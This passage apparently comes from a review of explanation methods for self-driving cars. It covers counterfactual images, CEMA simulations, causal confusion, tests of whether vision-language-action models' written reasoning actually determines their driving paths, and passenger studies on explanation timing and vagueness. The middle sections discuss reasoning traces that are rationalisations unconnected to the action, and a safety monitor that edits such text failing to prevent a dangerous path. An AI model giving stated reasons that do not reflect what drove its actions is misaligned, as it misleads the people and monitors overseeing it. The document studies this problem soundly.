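The difference in predictions is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0028). The study is more informative than a survey of preferences because participants had to predict what the classifier would do, and because the classifier had a real fault, known to the experimenters, that participants could find. But the comparison group had no explanations, so the study doesn't show that counterfactual images work better than heat maps or a plain sentence. Seven of the 20 people who saw the images still did not mention the fault.

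Researchers were still developing counterfactual images in 2025, for example in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025).

### Simulating other versions of an event

Editing an image can test a claim about the policy, but testing a claim about the whole event requires a simulation in which other road users also respond.

In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023) run such simulations with a method called CEMA. It works with any system if researchers have a simulator that can produce a range of likely futures for it. The team tried CEMA on IGP2, a planner that predicts where other vehicles are heading and simulates possible manoeuvres before choosing one. Several of the same researchers later wrote the study of how people explain cars' behaviour, which was the source of the HEADD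 explanations.

When a passenger asks about an action, CEMA rewinds the scene to a moment before it and simulates 100 different continuations. In some of them, the car takes the action again. CEMA then looks for two kinds of cause. For a mechanistic explanation, it fits a simple statistical model that predicts the action from what the other vehicles did, such as slowing down or turning, and ranks these features by their weight. For a teleological explanation, it takes each thing that the planner tries to achieve or avoid and calculates

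average score when the car takes the action − average score when it does not.

These scores include journey time, collisions and harsh acceleration. In one scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the self-driving car and slows down to turn right, and the self-driving car changes lanes. CEMA gives a shorter journey as the main purpose of the lane change and the other vehicle's slowing as a cause.

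CEMA's ranking comes from work by Quillien and Lucas on how people choose causes. They propose that people imagine alternatives close to what really happened and pick the factors most strongly correlated with the outcome across those alternatives. CEMA applies this theory to simulations of the actual planner, which HEADD's human writers could not do.

For the braking case, suppose the car ahead slows in 50 of the 100 simulations, and the self-driving car slows in 48 of those and in only 2 of the others. CEMA would rank the slowing of the car ahead very high. But if the truck stayed parked in all 100 simulations, its presence could not correlate with anything, so CEMA would leave it out. That omission would be correct for the original car but not for the cautious one. CEMA could express C ("To be able to stop if someone stepped out") only as a reduction in collisions, and only if someone stepped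 out in some of the simulations.

Gyevnar and colleagues found that CEMA's answers in four traffic scenarios agreed with explanations by the planner's designers. Designers can read every step of their own planner, so they are much better judges of faithfulness than people who have only watched a video. CEMA also identified the same main causes when the researchers increased one scenario to 20 vehicles, which produced 180 features. Its answers changed little when they used as few as five simulations or made the predictions of other drivers' behaviour less accurate. However, four scenarios are a small sample, and the method needs a good simulator of both the car and the surrounding traffic.

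They also asked 200 people to rate CEMA's explanations alongside the 25 best human explanations of each scenario. CEMA's averaged 3.31 out of 5, and the human ones scored 0.16 lower. The paper reports *p* = 0.21 for this difference, although the standard error of 0.08 would normally give about 0.05. Either way, people rated CEMA's explanations about as highly as the best human ones. As with HEADD, these ratings are evidence of plausibility, while evidence of faithfulness comes from the comparison with the designers.

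### When a policy learns the wrong cause

CEMA relies on correlation, which is a weakness if two things nearly always happen together in the simulations. A policy that learns by copying human drivers has a similar problem, because the recordings show what the drivers did but not what they were responding to.

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine describe the problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). Suppose the training images include the dashboard, where an indicator comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy can predict the driver's braking very well from this indicator. On the road, the indicator stays off until the policy itself brakes, so the policy may never start braking. An identical network that can't see the dashboard has less information but drives better. The driving example is an illustration, but they found the same pattern in experiments with computer games and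 simulated control tasks, where they added a record of the previous action to the input.

In a hypothetical recording, a pedestrian steps out, the driver brakes and the car's brake indicator comes on. The policy also chooses to brake. It still brakes if engineers erase the pedestrian and leave the indicator on, but not if they erase the indicator and leave the pedestrian. The faithful explanation is therefore that the policy brakes because the car's own brake indicator is on. An onlooker would credit the pedestrian instead, and the policy's agreement with the driver would seem to confirm this. Most passengers would think the faithful explanation was nonsense, but it tells engineers what to fix.

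The test works only if somebody thinks to check the indicator, or if a method such as causal filtering draws attention to it. The test also has to vary things separately when they usually occur together. Erasing both the pedestrian and the indicator would stop the car from braking without showing which of them mattered.

The car in the braking case could have acquired its defect in this way. Perhaps the human drivers in its training recordings usually approached hidden crossings behind another car that also slowed down. That car's brake lights would predict the drivers' behaviour almost as well as the view of the crossing did, and the policy could have learned to rely on the lights alone. Explanation A would then be true of the drivers but not of the policy that copied them.

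### How a 2026 model supports its claim to be explainable

Driving researchers still call models explainable without testing them in this way. Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, present a network that takes a dashcam image and selects from the four actions and 21 reasons in BDD-OIA. They argue that in earlier networks of this kind, the part that predicts reasons receives no information about which action the network has chosen. Their network gives that part the probability of each action.

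They support their claim with these results on BDD-OIA, where F1 has a maximum of 1:

| Measure | Their model | Best earlier result they report |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human-labelled reasons (overall F1) | 0.551 | 0.538 |
| Agreement with human-labelled actions (overall F1) | 0.710 | 0.734 |
| Agreement on action and reason together (overall joint F1) | 0.487 | 0.462 |

Hosseini Azad and colleagues introduced the joint score, which counts an action and a reason as correct only if both match the human labels and form one of 33 sensible pairs, such as stopping for a red light. They say the score demonstrates "actual explainability" and that the model made the correct decision for the correct reason in 48.73% of cases.

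That reading is mistaken because an F1 score is not a percentage of cases, and because a reason that matches a human label may not be the reason for the network's decision. A network that stopped because of a gleam on a building but reported "red traffic light" would receive full marks if the light was red. The joint score is still better than scoring actions and reasons separately, since it penalises combinations that make no sense.

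Passing the action on to the part that predicts reasons lets the reason depend on the action, but doesn't make it faithful either. A faithful reason must report what led to the action. When Hosseini Azad and colleagues trained a version of the network on reasons alone and supplied it with the correct actions, its score for reasons rose to 0.607. This suggests that knowing the action makes the human label easier to guess, as Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues found with the sentences in BDD-X. A person making up a reason afterwards would also work from the action.

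The human labels are not entirely reliable. Hosseini Azad and colleagues show two images in which they consider the labels wrong and the network right. The F1 score counts the network's answers there as errors.

They also offer Grad-CAM heat maps, which they describe as consistent with the reasons in the text. They cite earlier work to argue that Grad-CAM passes the sanity checks and therefore provides "true interpretability", but those checks can only rule out maps that ignore the network. They computed each map from the actions and the reasons together, with equal weight, so a bright patch over a pedestrian could mean that the pedestrian affected the choice to stop, or only the choice of the label "pedestrian".

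The paper reports no test that alters the input. One would be fairly simple to add, since the network needs only a single image. Researchers could erase the object named in each reason, fill in a realistic background, and count how often the chosen action changes. They would also need to erase other objects of similar size, to check that the editing itself did not cause the change.

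## Whether a model's written reasoning determines its path

A network trained on BDD-OIA picks its reasons from a list of 21, while a VLA writes its reasoning trace in free text. The VLA usually writes the trace before it outputs a trajectory, so the trace looks like a step in the decision. In 2026 several research groups tested whether it is one, mostly by changing the text and checking whether the trajectory changed.

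### How a VLA produces a sentence and a path

The Alpamayo models have two main parts. The first, a vision-language model from NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason family, processes the camera images and the car's recent motion, then writes a sentence such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side". NVIDIA calls this sentence a chain of causation. The second part, the action expert, refines random numbers step by step into a trajectory, guided by the first part's internal state.

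Manalu and colleagues describe the driving VLAs they tested in two steps:

*c* ~ *p*(*c* | *x*)

*a* ~ *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*)

*x* is the input, *c* is the text and *a* is the trajectory. ~ means the model draws one output from the probability distribution on the right. The second line contains both *c* and *x*, but the formula doesn't fix how much each contributes to the trajectory.

Other VLAs connect the reasoning to the path differently. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then builds the path from a fixed list of small movements, and each movement it picks depends on all the text before it. In ORION, the language model passes the planner a set of numbers rather than the words. OmniDrive's planner doesn't use the reasoning, so Manalu and colleagues left that model out.

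They tested two versions of Alpamayo. They describe the first, Alpamayo-R1, as having learned only by imitating examples. Its successor, Alpamayo-1.5, has the same architecture but was also trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes those that earn a higher reward more likely.

Developers offer the trace as an explanation largely because people can read it. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey by NVIDIA researchers of 171 papers, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that people can also check a trace against traffic rules and show it to passengers. But they warn that a trace may look like reasoning even when a separate component produced the action. They define "action-grounded reasoning" as intermediate steps that organise information for the driving decision, whether or not anyone can read them. This definition can include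 a predicted image of the street two seconds ahead, but it excludes even a well-written paragraph if the text has no influence on the planner.

### Four properties of a trace

Suppose the car in the braking case is a VLA, and just before it slowed it wrote "Slow down because a truck hides the crossing." This is explanation A in the form of a trace. The engineers now leave the images alone and replace the text. Their results, again invented, are these:

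| Text supplied to the model | What the car does |
|---|---|
| "Slow down because a truck hides the crossing" | Slows sharply |
| "Keep speed because the road ahead is clear" | Slows just as sharply |
| No text | Slows just as sharply |

People who call a trace good may mean any of four things:

| Property | How to test it | The trace in the braking case |
|---|---|---|
| It is true of the scene | Compare it with the street | Passes, since a truck did hide the crossing |
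| It agrees with the path | Compare the manoeuvre in the text with the trajectory | Passes, since the text calls for slowing and the car slowed |
| It improves driving | Compare the model with one that has no reasoning text | Unknown |
| It determines the path | Change the text and hold the images fixed | Fails |

Someone who checked this trace against the video and the trajectory would find nothing wrong with it. But the model could have produced the trace and the trajectory separately from the images, so they could agree even if neither depended on the other.

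Written reasoning can also improve driving without determining the path. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* calls reasoning functional if it improves performance, and treats this as separate from faithfulness. Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may be most useful during training. A model could learn from it which parts of a scene matter and then drive well without writing any reasoning.

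### How far a path moves

The usual measure of the difference between two trajectories is average displacement error (ADE), the average distance between matching positions:

ADE = (1/*T*) Σₜ ‖*a*ₜ − *a*′ₜ‖

where *a*ₜ and *a*′ₜ are the positions at time step *t* in the two trajectories, and *T* is the number of steps. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s. One trajectory keeps that speed and the other brakes at 4 m/s², so after *t* seconds they are 2*t*² metres apart. At half-second steps the distances are 0.5, 2, 4.5 and 8 metres, which gives an ADE of 3.75 metres over two seconds. The distance at the last step, 8 metres, is the final displacement error.

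Researchers normally use ADE to compare a model's path with the one a human drove, so a lower value means a more accurate model. Manalu and colleagues instead use it to compare the same model's paths before and after a change to the text, where a higher value means the change had more effect. But ADE doesn't measure direction, so it can't show whether the path moved as the new text required or the opposite way.

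### Replacing and deleting the text

Manalu and colleagues changed the reasoning of four VLAs in five ways. They deleted it, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, inserted a decision from another scene, had a language model rewrite the decision as a different one, or negated the decision with a fixed template. They also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase, to exclude sensitivity to wording alone.

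The table gives the average effects in metres of ADE. The ORION results come from the DriveLM validation set (799 scenes), and the others come from 349 real driving events in an NVIDIA dataset. The last row shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras.

| Change | ORION | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text deleted | 0.178 | 0.667 | 0.219 | 0.005 |
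| Filler | 0.194 | 0.440 | 0.027 | 0.098 |
| Decision from another scene | 0.022 | 0.112 | 0.070 | 0.475 |
| Decision rewritten | −0.018 | 0.261 | 0.483 | 0.639 |
| Decision negated | 0.107 | 0.037 | 0.101 | 0.600 |
| Cameras blanked | 2.41 | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

Removing the reasoning text affected ORION and AutoVLA more than changing its meaning did. AutoVLA showed the same pattern on DriveLM. Both models seem to depend much more on having some text in place of the reasoning than on what that text means.

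Alpamayo-1.5 showed the reverse pattern. Deleting its text moved the path by half a centimetre on average, while each change to the decision in the text moved it by about half a metre or more. So the content of the text affects the path. Perhaps the images make up for missing text but counteract text that contradicts them.

Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak because even the largest of these effects is only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a severe comparison, because a model without camera images has lost nearly everything it needs, whereas changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" should move the path by perhaps a metre. An average change of 0.64 metres could mean that the path follows the text closely in scenes that require small sideways moves, or that it barely changes in scenes where the new text requires a stop, which should move it much further. To distinguish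 the two, researchers would have to compare each path with the manoeuvre that the new text requires.

They made a comparison of this kind only for unedited text. Where a model had written that it would go left or right, they checked which side its trajectory ended on:

| Model and data | Ended on the side given in the text | Typical gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
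| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA data | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA data | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

AutoVLA's text agrees closely with its path, but changing the text's meaning has little effect on the path. One likely reason is that AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a left turn. Agreement between text and path is therefore poor evidence that one determines the other.

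Both Alpamayo models did no better than chance. The test can mark a correct description wrong, because a car that nudges left within its lane will still end up on the right if the road bends right. But real nudges should have pushed the two groups of paths apart, and for Alpamayo-1.5 the medians differed by a centimetre. Surprisingly, the model whose path responds most to changes in its text describes its direction this badly.

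Manalu and colleagues also erased the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a parked truck, and ran the model again. The software they used filled in the background and removed shadows and reflections. They prepared 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. In every case they evaluated, the new text no longer treated the erased object as present or relevant. However, the path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left, but the model drove almost the same path.

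A model's actions can also change while its written reasoning stays the same. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which small changes to the camera images altered Alpamayo-R1's actions, sometimes enough to cause a collision, without changing its text.

### Contradictory text in a single scene

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found no effect of text on Alpamayo-1.5's path. They used one scene, in which a car accelerates through a green light, and gave the model five texts that contradicted the scene or each other. The texts described a pedestrian near the crossing, a red light requiring emergency braking, fast acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. Alpamayo-1.5's five trajectories stayed close together, though they should have spread apart if the text determined the path.

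Chembu and colleagues then hid the images, the car's motion history, or both. They judged from plots how much the five texts separated the paths, and the table shows their judgments.

| What the model still received besides the text | Alpamayo-1.5 | OpenREAD |
|---|---|---|
| Images and motion history | No effect | No effect |
| Images only | No effect | No effect |
| Motion history only | No effect | Some effect |
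| Neither | No effect | Good effect |

The text did not affect the path of OpenREAD, another driving VLA, while the model had images, but the model followed the text once the images were removed. Similarly, the cautious car's planner checked for a hidden crossing only when it found no brake lights.

The result for Alpamayo-1.5 is harder to accept. With both other inputs hidden, only the text differed between runs, yet changing it had no effect. Either the action expert doesn't use the text, or the replacement text never reached it. Manalu and colleagues found a clear effect in the same model across hundreds of events, and *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* also says that edits change the path in Alpamayo planners. The replacement may therefore have failed in the single-scene test. Even if it worked, one scene is weak evidence of how often text matters.

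The rest of CausalDriveBench is much larger, with 7,285 questions about causes and 1,000 reference trajectories for altered scenes. For example, a question may ask what the car would have done if the light had been red. Across 13 models, the error of a model's ordinary trajectories had almost no correlation with its score on the questions (−0.1). Many models also kept almost the same path when a prompt described a changed scene. ORION did so in 98.7% of cases and Alpamayo-1.5 in 34%.

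But these prompts changed the scene only in words, while the cameras still showed the original street. It may be sensible for a car to follow its cameras when text contradicts them. The questions are also about why the recorded cars acted as they did, and people drove those cars. A model could therefore answer every question correctly without identifying any cause of its own path.

### When text and path share a cause

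A model's written reasoning may still explain its path even if changing the text does not change the path. Similarly, pushing a speedometer needle to a different number does not change the car's speed, but an untouched needle still shows the speed because the turning of the wheels determines the reading.

Text and path can be related in a similar way. Suppose the VLA in the braking case detects the brake lights, which causes it both to slow down and to write "Slow down because the car ahead is braking." Replacing the text would not change the path, yet the original text would correctly report what determined it. The trace about the truck, by contrast, would be a rationalisation.

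Engineers can distinguish these two traces by changing the images instead of the text. Removing the brake lights should change both the path and a faithful text about them. Removing the truck would change a text that cites it, but in this case the car would slow just as sharply. Manalu and colleagues ran removal tests of this kind, and the text stopped mentioning the removed objects. This shows only that the text depends on what is in the images. A test of the explanation must also check that removing a cited object changes the path in the way the text implies, and that removing other objects doesn't.

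If the path stays the same when the written reasoning changes, this refutes the stronger claim that the car decides what to do by writing out its reasons. An engineer could not correct such a car's driving by correcting its text, and a safety monitor that replaced dangerous text would not prevent a dangerous path.

Even if editing the trace changes the path, the stated reason may have no effect, because a trace contains both a manoeuvre and a reason. Manalu and colleagues edited the whole sentence for the Alpamayo models, so a change in the path may show only that the car follows the manoeuvre. "Slow down because a truck hides the crossing" and "Slow down because the car ahead is braking" call for the same manoeuvre. A car that slowed whenever the trace contained "slow down" would pass the replacement test with either sentence, even if only one gave the true reason. To find out whether the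 reason matters, researchers would need to change it and keep the manoeuvre the same.

The same problems affect language models that write out a chain of thought before answering. Jain and colleagues cite studies in which altering that chain often left the answer unchanged. Manalu and colleagues cite more recent warnings that neither a model's failure to mention an influential factor nor its success on one measure is enough to judge its faithfulness. In driving, the evidence is clearest against treating a trace as a faithful explanation by default, but it does not show that every trace is false.

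### Rewards for agreement

One remedy is to reward a model when its text and path agree. According to Chembu and colleagues, Alpamayo's reinforcement learning rewards good reasoning, agreement between reasoning and action, and a good trajectory. NVIDIA had found in its experiments that rewarding reasoning quality alone made the trajectories worse.

The difference between the two Alpamayo versions suggests that this training made the text affect the path more. Inserting another scene's decision moved the path by 0.07 metres in Alpamayo-R1 and 0.48 metres in Alpamayo-1.5, and negating the decision moved it by 0.10 and 0.60 metres. But agreement about left and right did not improve. The training also combined several rewards, so the comparison cannot isolate which of them had the effect.

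Chembu and colleagues suspect that the reward for agreement makes a model worse at answering causal questions. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% of their causal questions correctly, while the general-purpose model they treat as its parent answered 70.6%. OpenREAD, whose training rewarded correct answers separately from the path, scored 2.3 points below its own parent. They acknowledge that this is a hypothesis based on three models with different rewards, none of which they retrained. Alpamayo's score is also below the 45.8% expected from guessing, so difficulty with the answer format may explain part of the drop.

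*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* argues that agreement between a model's written reasoning and its action is too weak a standard. An annotator first compared 200 pairs of reasoning traces, written by Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. The later model often predicted the path better even where its reasoning was the same or worse.

They then divided a trace into a scene description *z*₁, a justification *z*₂ and a choice of manoeuvre *z*₃. With *o* for the model's observations and *a* for the path, they check five pairs:

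- *o* and *z*₁: does the description fit the scene?
- *z*₁ and *z*₂: does the justification follow from the description?
- *z*₂ and *z*₃: does the manoeuvre follow from the justification?
- *z*₃ and *a*: does the path carry out the manoeuvre?
- *z*₂ and *a*: does the path fit the justification?

A trace counts as consistent only if all five pairs pass. The researchers trained a critic called Pinocchio to judge the pairs, using labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 100 traces, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of the cases compared, depending on the pair. The researchers then used Pinocchio's judgements as a reward while training their own driving model. The table shows results for about 20,000 scenes from Germany, a country absent from the training data. ADE here is the distance from the path a human drove.

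| Training | ADE | Traces with all five pairs consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Reward for an accurate path | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reward for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Pinocchio's reward produced the most consistent traces but slightly reduced accuracy. But the comparison favours it because Gemini both supplied the critic's labels and judged the final results.

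The researchers also painted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model responded appropriately in both text and path in 7.6% of cases, against 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. They describe this as 1.6 times better, but if each model produced one response per scene, the difference is about five successes against three, which is far too few to show that either model is better.

They acknowledge a greater limitation. A trace must pass all five checks to be faithful by their definition, but passing does not make it faithful, because the model may compute its path without using the text. In the braking case, a trace would pass if it described the truck and the crossing, justified slowing by saying that the crossing is hidden, and decided to slow, and if the path then slowed. A trace about the brake lights would also pass, so Pinocchio could not show which of the two gave the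 true reason.

Their strict definition of faithfulness is also hard for any practical car to meet. It requires the path to depend on the scene only through the trace, and in the last step only through the choice of manoeuvre. But "follow the vehicle ahead" doesn't include the distance to that vehicle or the curve of the road, which the planner also needs. Relying entirely on text would also be dangerous if the model wrote "the road is clear" while its cameras showed a pedestrian. It might be better to require that the trace include the main factors that affected the path, while letting the planner use the images for details and to override mistakes in the trace.

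### Labels from a planner's own record

Another remedy is to improve the examples that teach a model to write its reasoning. People or other models usually write these examples after the event, so a VLA learns to give reasons that sound good. In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao and colleagues instead use software to generate the text from records that their rule-based planners left in simulation.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) was trained on 77,558 moments of simulated driving, with the text placed before the path. All versions learned from the same paths and differed only in the text. The table gives the results for three cameras. Average displacement error (ADE) is the average distance between the predicted path and the planner's path over three seconds, and the miss rate is the share of predictions whose error exceeded a set limit.

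| Text in training | ADE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 m | 8.30% |
| Short: what the planner decided | 0.28 m | 6.90% |
| Detailed: also how it decided | 0.26 m | 6.40% |

With eight cameras, detailed text reduced the ADE from 0.54 to 0.26 metres, which is good evidence that the text improves predictions in simulation. Most of the benefit came from the short version, which gives the planner's main constraint and decision, so the full sequence of steps mattered less.

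Gao and colleagues go further and say that the reasoning is tied to the motion "by construction". That is true of the labels, because one run of the planner produced both the text and the path. But the trained VLA does not run the planner. It has learned to produce similar text and paths from camera images, and it may use different cues for each. In the braking case, a planner's record might correctly give the closing gap as the reason for slowing. A VLA trained on many such records could learn to cite the gap in its text but brake in response to the brake lights.

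The gains in accuracy don't rule this out, because they could come from what the network learned during training rather than from the text it writes as it drives. Manalu and colleagues' replacement test would help to separate these explanations. In the simulation, unlike in real recordings, researchers also know the planner's rules. They could widen the gap, leave the brake lights on, and see whether the VLA's text and path both change as the planner's would.

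### Facts that can rule out a path

Jain and colleagues avoid the question of what happens inside a VLA by using one model to describe the scene and another to plan the path. The first, a vision-language model, fills in a fact sheet with entries such as the colour of the traffic light and the gap to the vehicle ahead. The second, a planner called Drive-JEPA that they leave unchanged, proposes 32 paths. A simple program then removes any path that conflicts with a fact, for instance by crossing the stop line at a red light, and the planner chooses from the rest. If every path conflicts, the planner's original choice stands.

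They ask three questions of each fact: whether it is right, whether the system uses it, and whether it helps. They measure driving with a simulator score that combines safety, progress and comfort. On a set of difficult scenes, the planner scored 41.2 alone and 43.6 with the fact check. To see whether the content of the facts was responsible, they compared this result with two controls:

| Fact check compared with | Gain in points | 95% interval |
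|---|---|---|
| No fact check | 2.4 | 0.1 to 4.7 |
| A check that uses facts from another scene | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| A change to the next-best path in the same frames, with no facts | 2.0 | −0.1 to 4.2 |

The last interval includes zero, so the gain may come partly from abandoning the planner's first choice rather than from the facts. With exact facts from the map and annotations, the advantage over the corresponding control was 3.6 points, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.6, so accurate facts can help.

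They also gave the facts to a trained network that re-ranks the planner's paths. Removing the facts changed the network's choice in more than a third of frames, so it was using them. But text can influence a path without improving it, since the network scored 35.5 with the facts and 36.7 without them.

With the fact check, there is a known reason for every path removed, which no VLA trace in these studies can guarantee. That reason may still be false, since the simulator confirmed the stated fact in only 40% of the 1,221 frames where the check changed the path. If the fact sheet wrongly listed a green light as red, "because the light was red" would accurately explain why the program removed a path, even though the light was green. The explanation also covers only the removals, so it is as hard as before to know why the planner preferred one of the remaining paths. The sheet also has no entry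 for a crossing hidden by a truck.

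## Explanations judged by their effect on passengers and drivers

A passenger hears or reads a car's explanation but cannot edit the car's reasoning trace or erase a truck from its camera images. Many researchers judge explanations by whether they calm people, inform them or change what they do next. They recruit passengers and drivers, vary what the car tells them and record how they respond. The same explanation can succeed by one measure and fail by another, so researchers also decide what an explanation is for when they choose a measure.

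### Seven outcomes

| Outcome | What it means | A typical way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | How far people say they trust the car | Ratings of its competence, predictability and dependability |
| Felt safety | How safe people feel during the ride | Agreement with statements about safety |
| Anxiety | How uneasy the ride makes them | Ratings of words such as "fearful", or a button to press when uneasy |
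| Situation awareness | Whether they know what is happening around the car | Pause the simulator, hide the road and ask what was there |
| Prediction | Whether they can anticipate the car's actions | Show a new scene and ask what the car will do |
| Takeover performance | How well a driver takes control when necessary | The time until she steers or brakes, and how safely she then drives |
| Calibrated trust | Whether trust is high where the car is reliable and low where it is not | Compare trust, or decisions to take control, on good and faulty drives |

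Researchers rely largely on what people report to measure trust, felt safety and anxiety. They can check the other four against events, for example by seeing whether the car slows when a passenger predicts it will.

Improving one outcome can make another worse. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues warn that high trust may reduce the attention people pay to the road, which makes a sudden takeover more dangerous. Evaluators can also mistake opinions about an outcome for the outcome itself. When Gyevnar and colleagues asked the HEADD raters whether an explanation would help them judge when to trust the car, they collected opinions about trust calibration rather than measuring it. The votes for UniDrive's text were likewise a form of stated trust.

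### Telling a driver what the car is doing, or why

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested whether a car should announce its action, the reason for it, or both. They put 64 university students in a simulator built around part of a Ford Mustang. The students drove for about half an hour, but the car braked by itself when a collision was imminent, for instance when a pedestrian ran into the road. Each student heard one kind of voice alert just before the car braked:

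- "Car is braking"
- "Obstacle ahead"
- "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"
- no message

Students who heard a reason, with or without the action, rated the car as more intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable than the other students did. Their four ratings totaled 24.3 out of 40 on average, compared with 21.4 for the others, a difference of just over half a standard deviation.

Students who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard the full message. Koo and colleagues suggest that announcing the action alone encouraged drivers to leave the driving to the car. But the full message also produced the most negative feelings, and they suggest this was because it gave drivers too much to process. The experiment did not test either suggestion.

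The driving result is tentative. Koo and colleagues analysed six measures of safe driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and found a significant effect only on road-edge excursions. The reported statistic, *F*(1, 60) = 6.92, corresponds to a *p* of about 0.011, which would not meet the threshold of about 0.008 (0.05/6) set by a standard correction for six tests.

The result for feelings is also inconsistent. The paper gives *p* < 0.001, but its statistic of 5.90 corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.02. It also describes higher scores as more positive, yet calls the group with the higher score the least positive. The scores probably count negative feelings, which would fit the conclusion but not the description of the scale.

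The Stanford dissertation *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving* reports four experiments, two of them in a real car on public roads, with messages on a screen. Advance messages reduced anxiety and increased alertness and trust, though too much information overwhelmed drivers. The Queensland review is consistent with these results. The evidence for giving drivers a short reason is therefore fairly good, but the comparisons were between kinds of content, and none tested whether people do better with a true reason than with a believable false one.

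### When to speak

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, tested the timing of explanations with 32 people in a simulator. This car did all the driving. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes:

- one without explanations
- one with an explanation seven seconds before the car did something unexpected
- one with an explanation within a second afterwards
- one in which the car gave a reason in advance and asked permission to act

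People trusted the car most when it explained its actions in advance, with messages such as "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." They trusted it less when it gave no explanation (*p* = 0.013), explained later (*p* = 0.018) or asked for permission (*p* = 0.04). Differences between these four conditions account for about 13% of the variation in trust ratings, once differences between people are set aside.

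In Du and colleagues' study, providing explanations did not by itself significantly increase trust compared with giving none (*p* = 0.48, averaged over the drives with earlier and later explanations). Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the conditions either.

Du and colleagues think timing explains why earlier experiments had conflicting results. In several that found benefits, the car gave a spoken explanation before acting. In a 2018 experiment by Körber and colleagues, the explanation came after the car had asked the driver to take over. It did not significantly increase trust, although drivers felt they understood the system better.

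The results also depended on how the researchers asked about trust. In the ratings after each drive, the car that asked permission scored lower on trust than the one that explained its actions in advance. When participants ranked all four drives by trust at the end, these two did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.31). Du and colleagues suggest that participants may have understood "trust" differently from how the questionnaire defined it.

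The comparison of timing has a weakness, because each condition used different incidents, according to the list of events. For example, the car slowed for an oversized vehicle in the condition with advance explanations, but changed lanes around a truck that had stopped abruptly in the one with later explanations. A car that reacts to an abrupt stop may seem less trustworthy no matter when it explains itself, so part of the difference may come from the incidents.

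Seven seconds' notice is also impossible for some manoeuvres. In the braking case, the car could not announce that it would slow for brake lights until they came on. But the parked truck was visible earlier, so a designer who wanted the benefits of advance notice could have the car announce the crossing hidden by the truck. Passengers might well trust that message more than a later one about the brake lights, even though the truck did not affect the car's braking.

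### Whether people want an explanation

A car could also explain its actions only when people want to know more. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *To Explain or Not to Explain*, asked 18 people to watch 38 short driving clips that included no explanations, imagine being passengers, and rate from 1 to 10 how necessary an explanation was. Average ratings for the clips ranged from 2.27 to 8.22.

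Raters agreed most about near-crashes and much less about ordinary driving. The standard deviation of the ratings for a single clip averaged 2.97, which is very large on a ten-point scale. With 18 raters, the standard error of each clip's average rating is about 0.7, so the highest- and lowest-rated clips clearly differ, but the order of those in between is unreliable.

Some of the disagreement may reflect how people drive. Shen and colleagues classified participants as aggressive or cautious drivers using answers to questions such as whether they usually exceeded the speed limit. The aggressive drivers gave ratings 18% lower on average than the cautious ones. A single policy on when to explain would therefore offer explanations too often for some passengers and too rarely for others.

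However, wanting an explanation is different from needing one to stay safe. The car's sharp slowing beside the truck would probably prompt passengers to ask why. In the engineers' third run, the car passed the truck smoothly and did not slow for the hidden crossing. This was more dangerous, but few passengers would have asked about it. A system that explains only when passengers want it to would not have explained this behaviour.

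### Vague messages and visible mistakes

Researchers also have to decide how much detail an explanation should reveal. If the car mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, the message "Stopping because cyclist is crossing my lane" exposes the mistake, while replacing "cyclist" with "road user" hides it because the term covers both.

In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) compared these options in a virtual-reality simulator study of 39 people. They adopted the broad definition from the 2021 survey, which does not require an explanation to be true. Each person took three drives of about four to five minutes. On one drive, the messages used vague words such as "vehicle" and "traffic sign". On the other two, the messages were specific, but the researchers inserted errors into 1 of 22 messages on one drive and 12 of 24 on the other. The car obeyed the rules of the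 road and avoided collisions on every drive.

The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 and how many times people pressed a button because they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

| Measure | Vague | Specific, about 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
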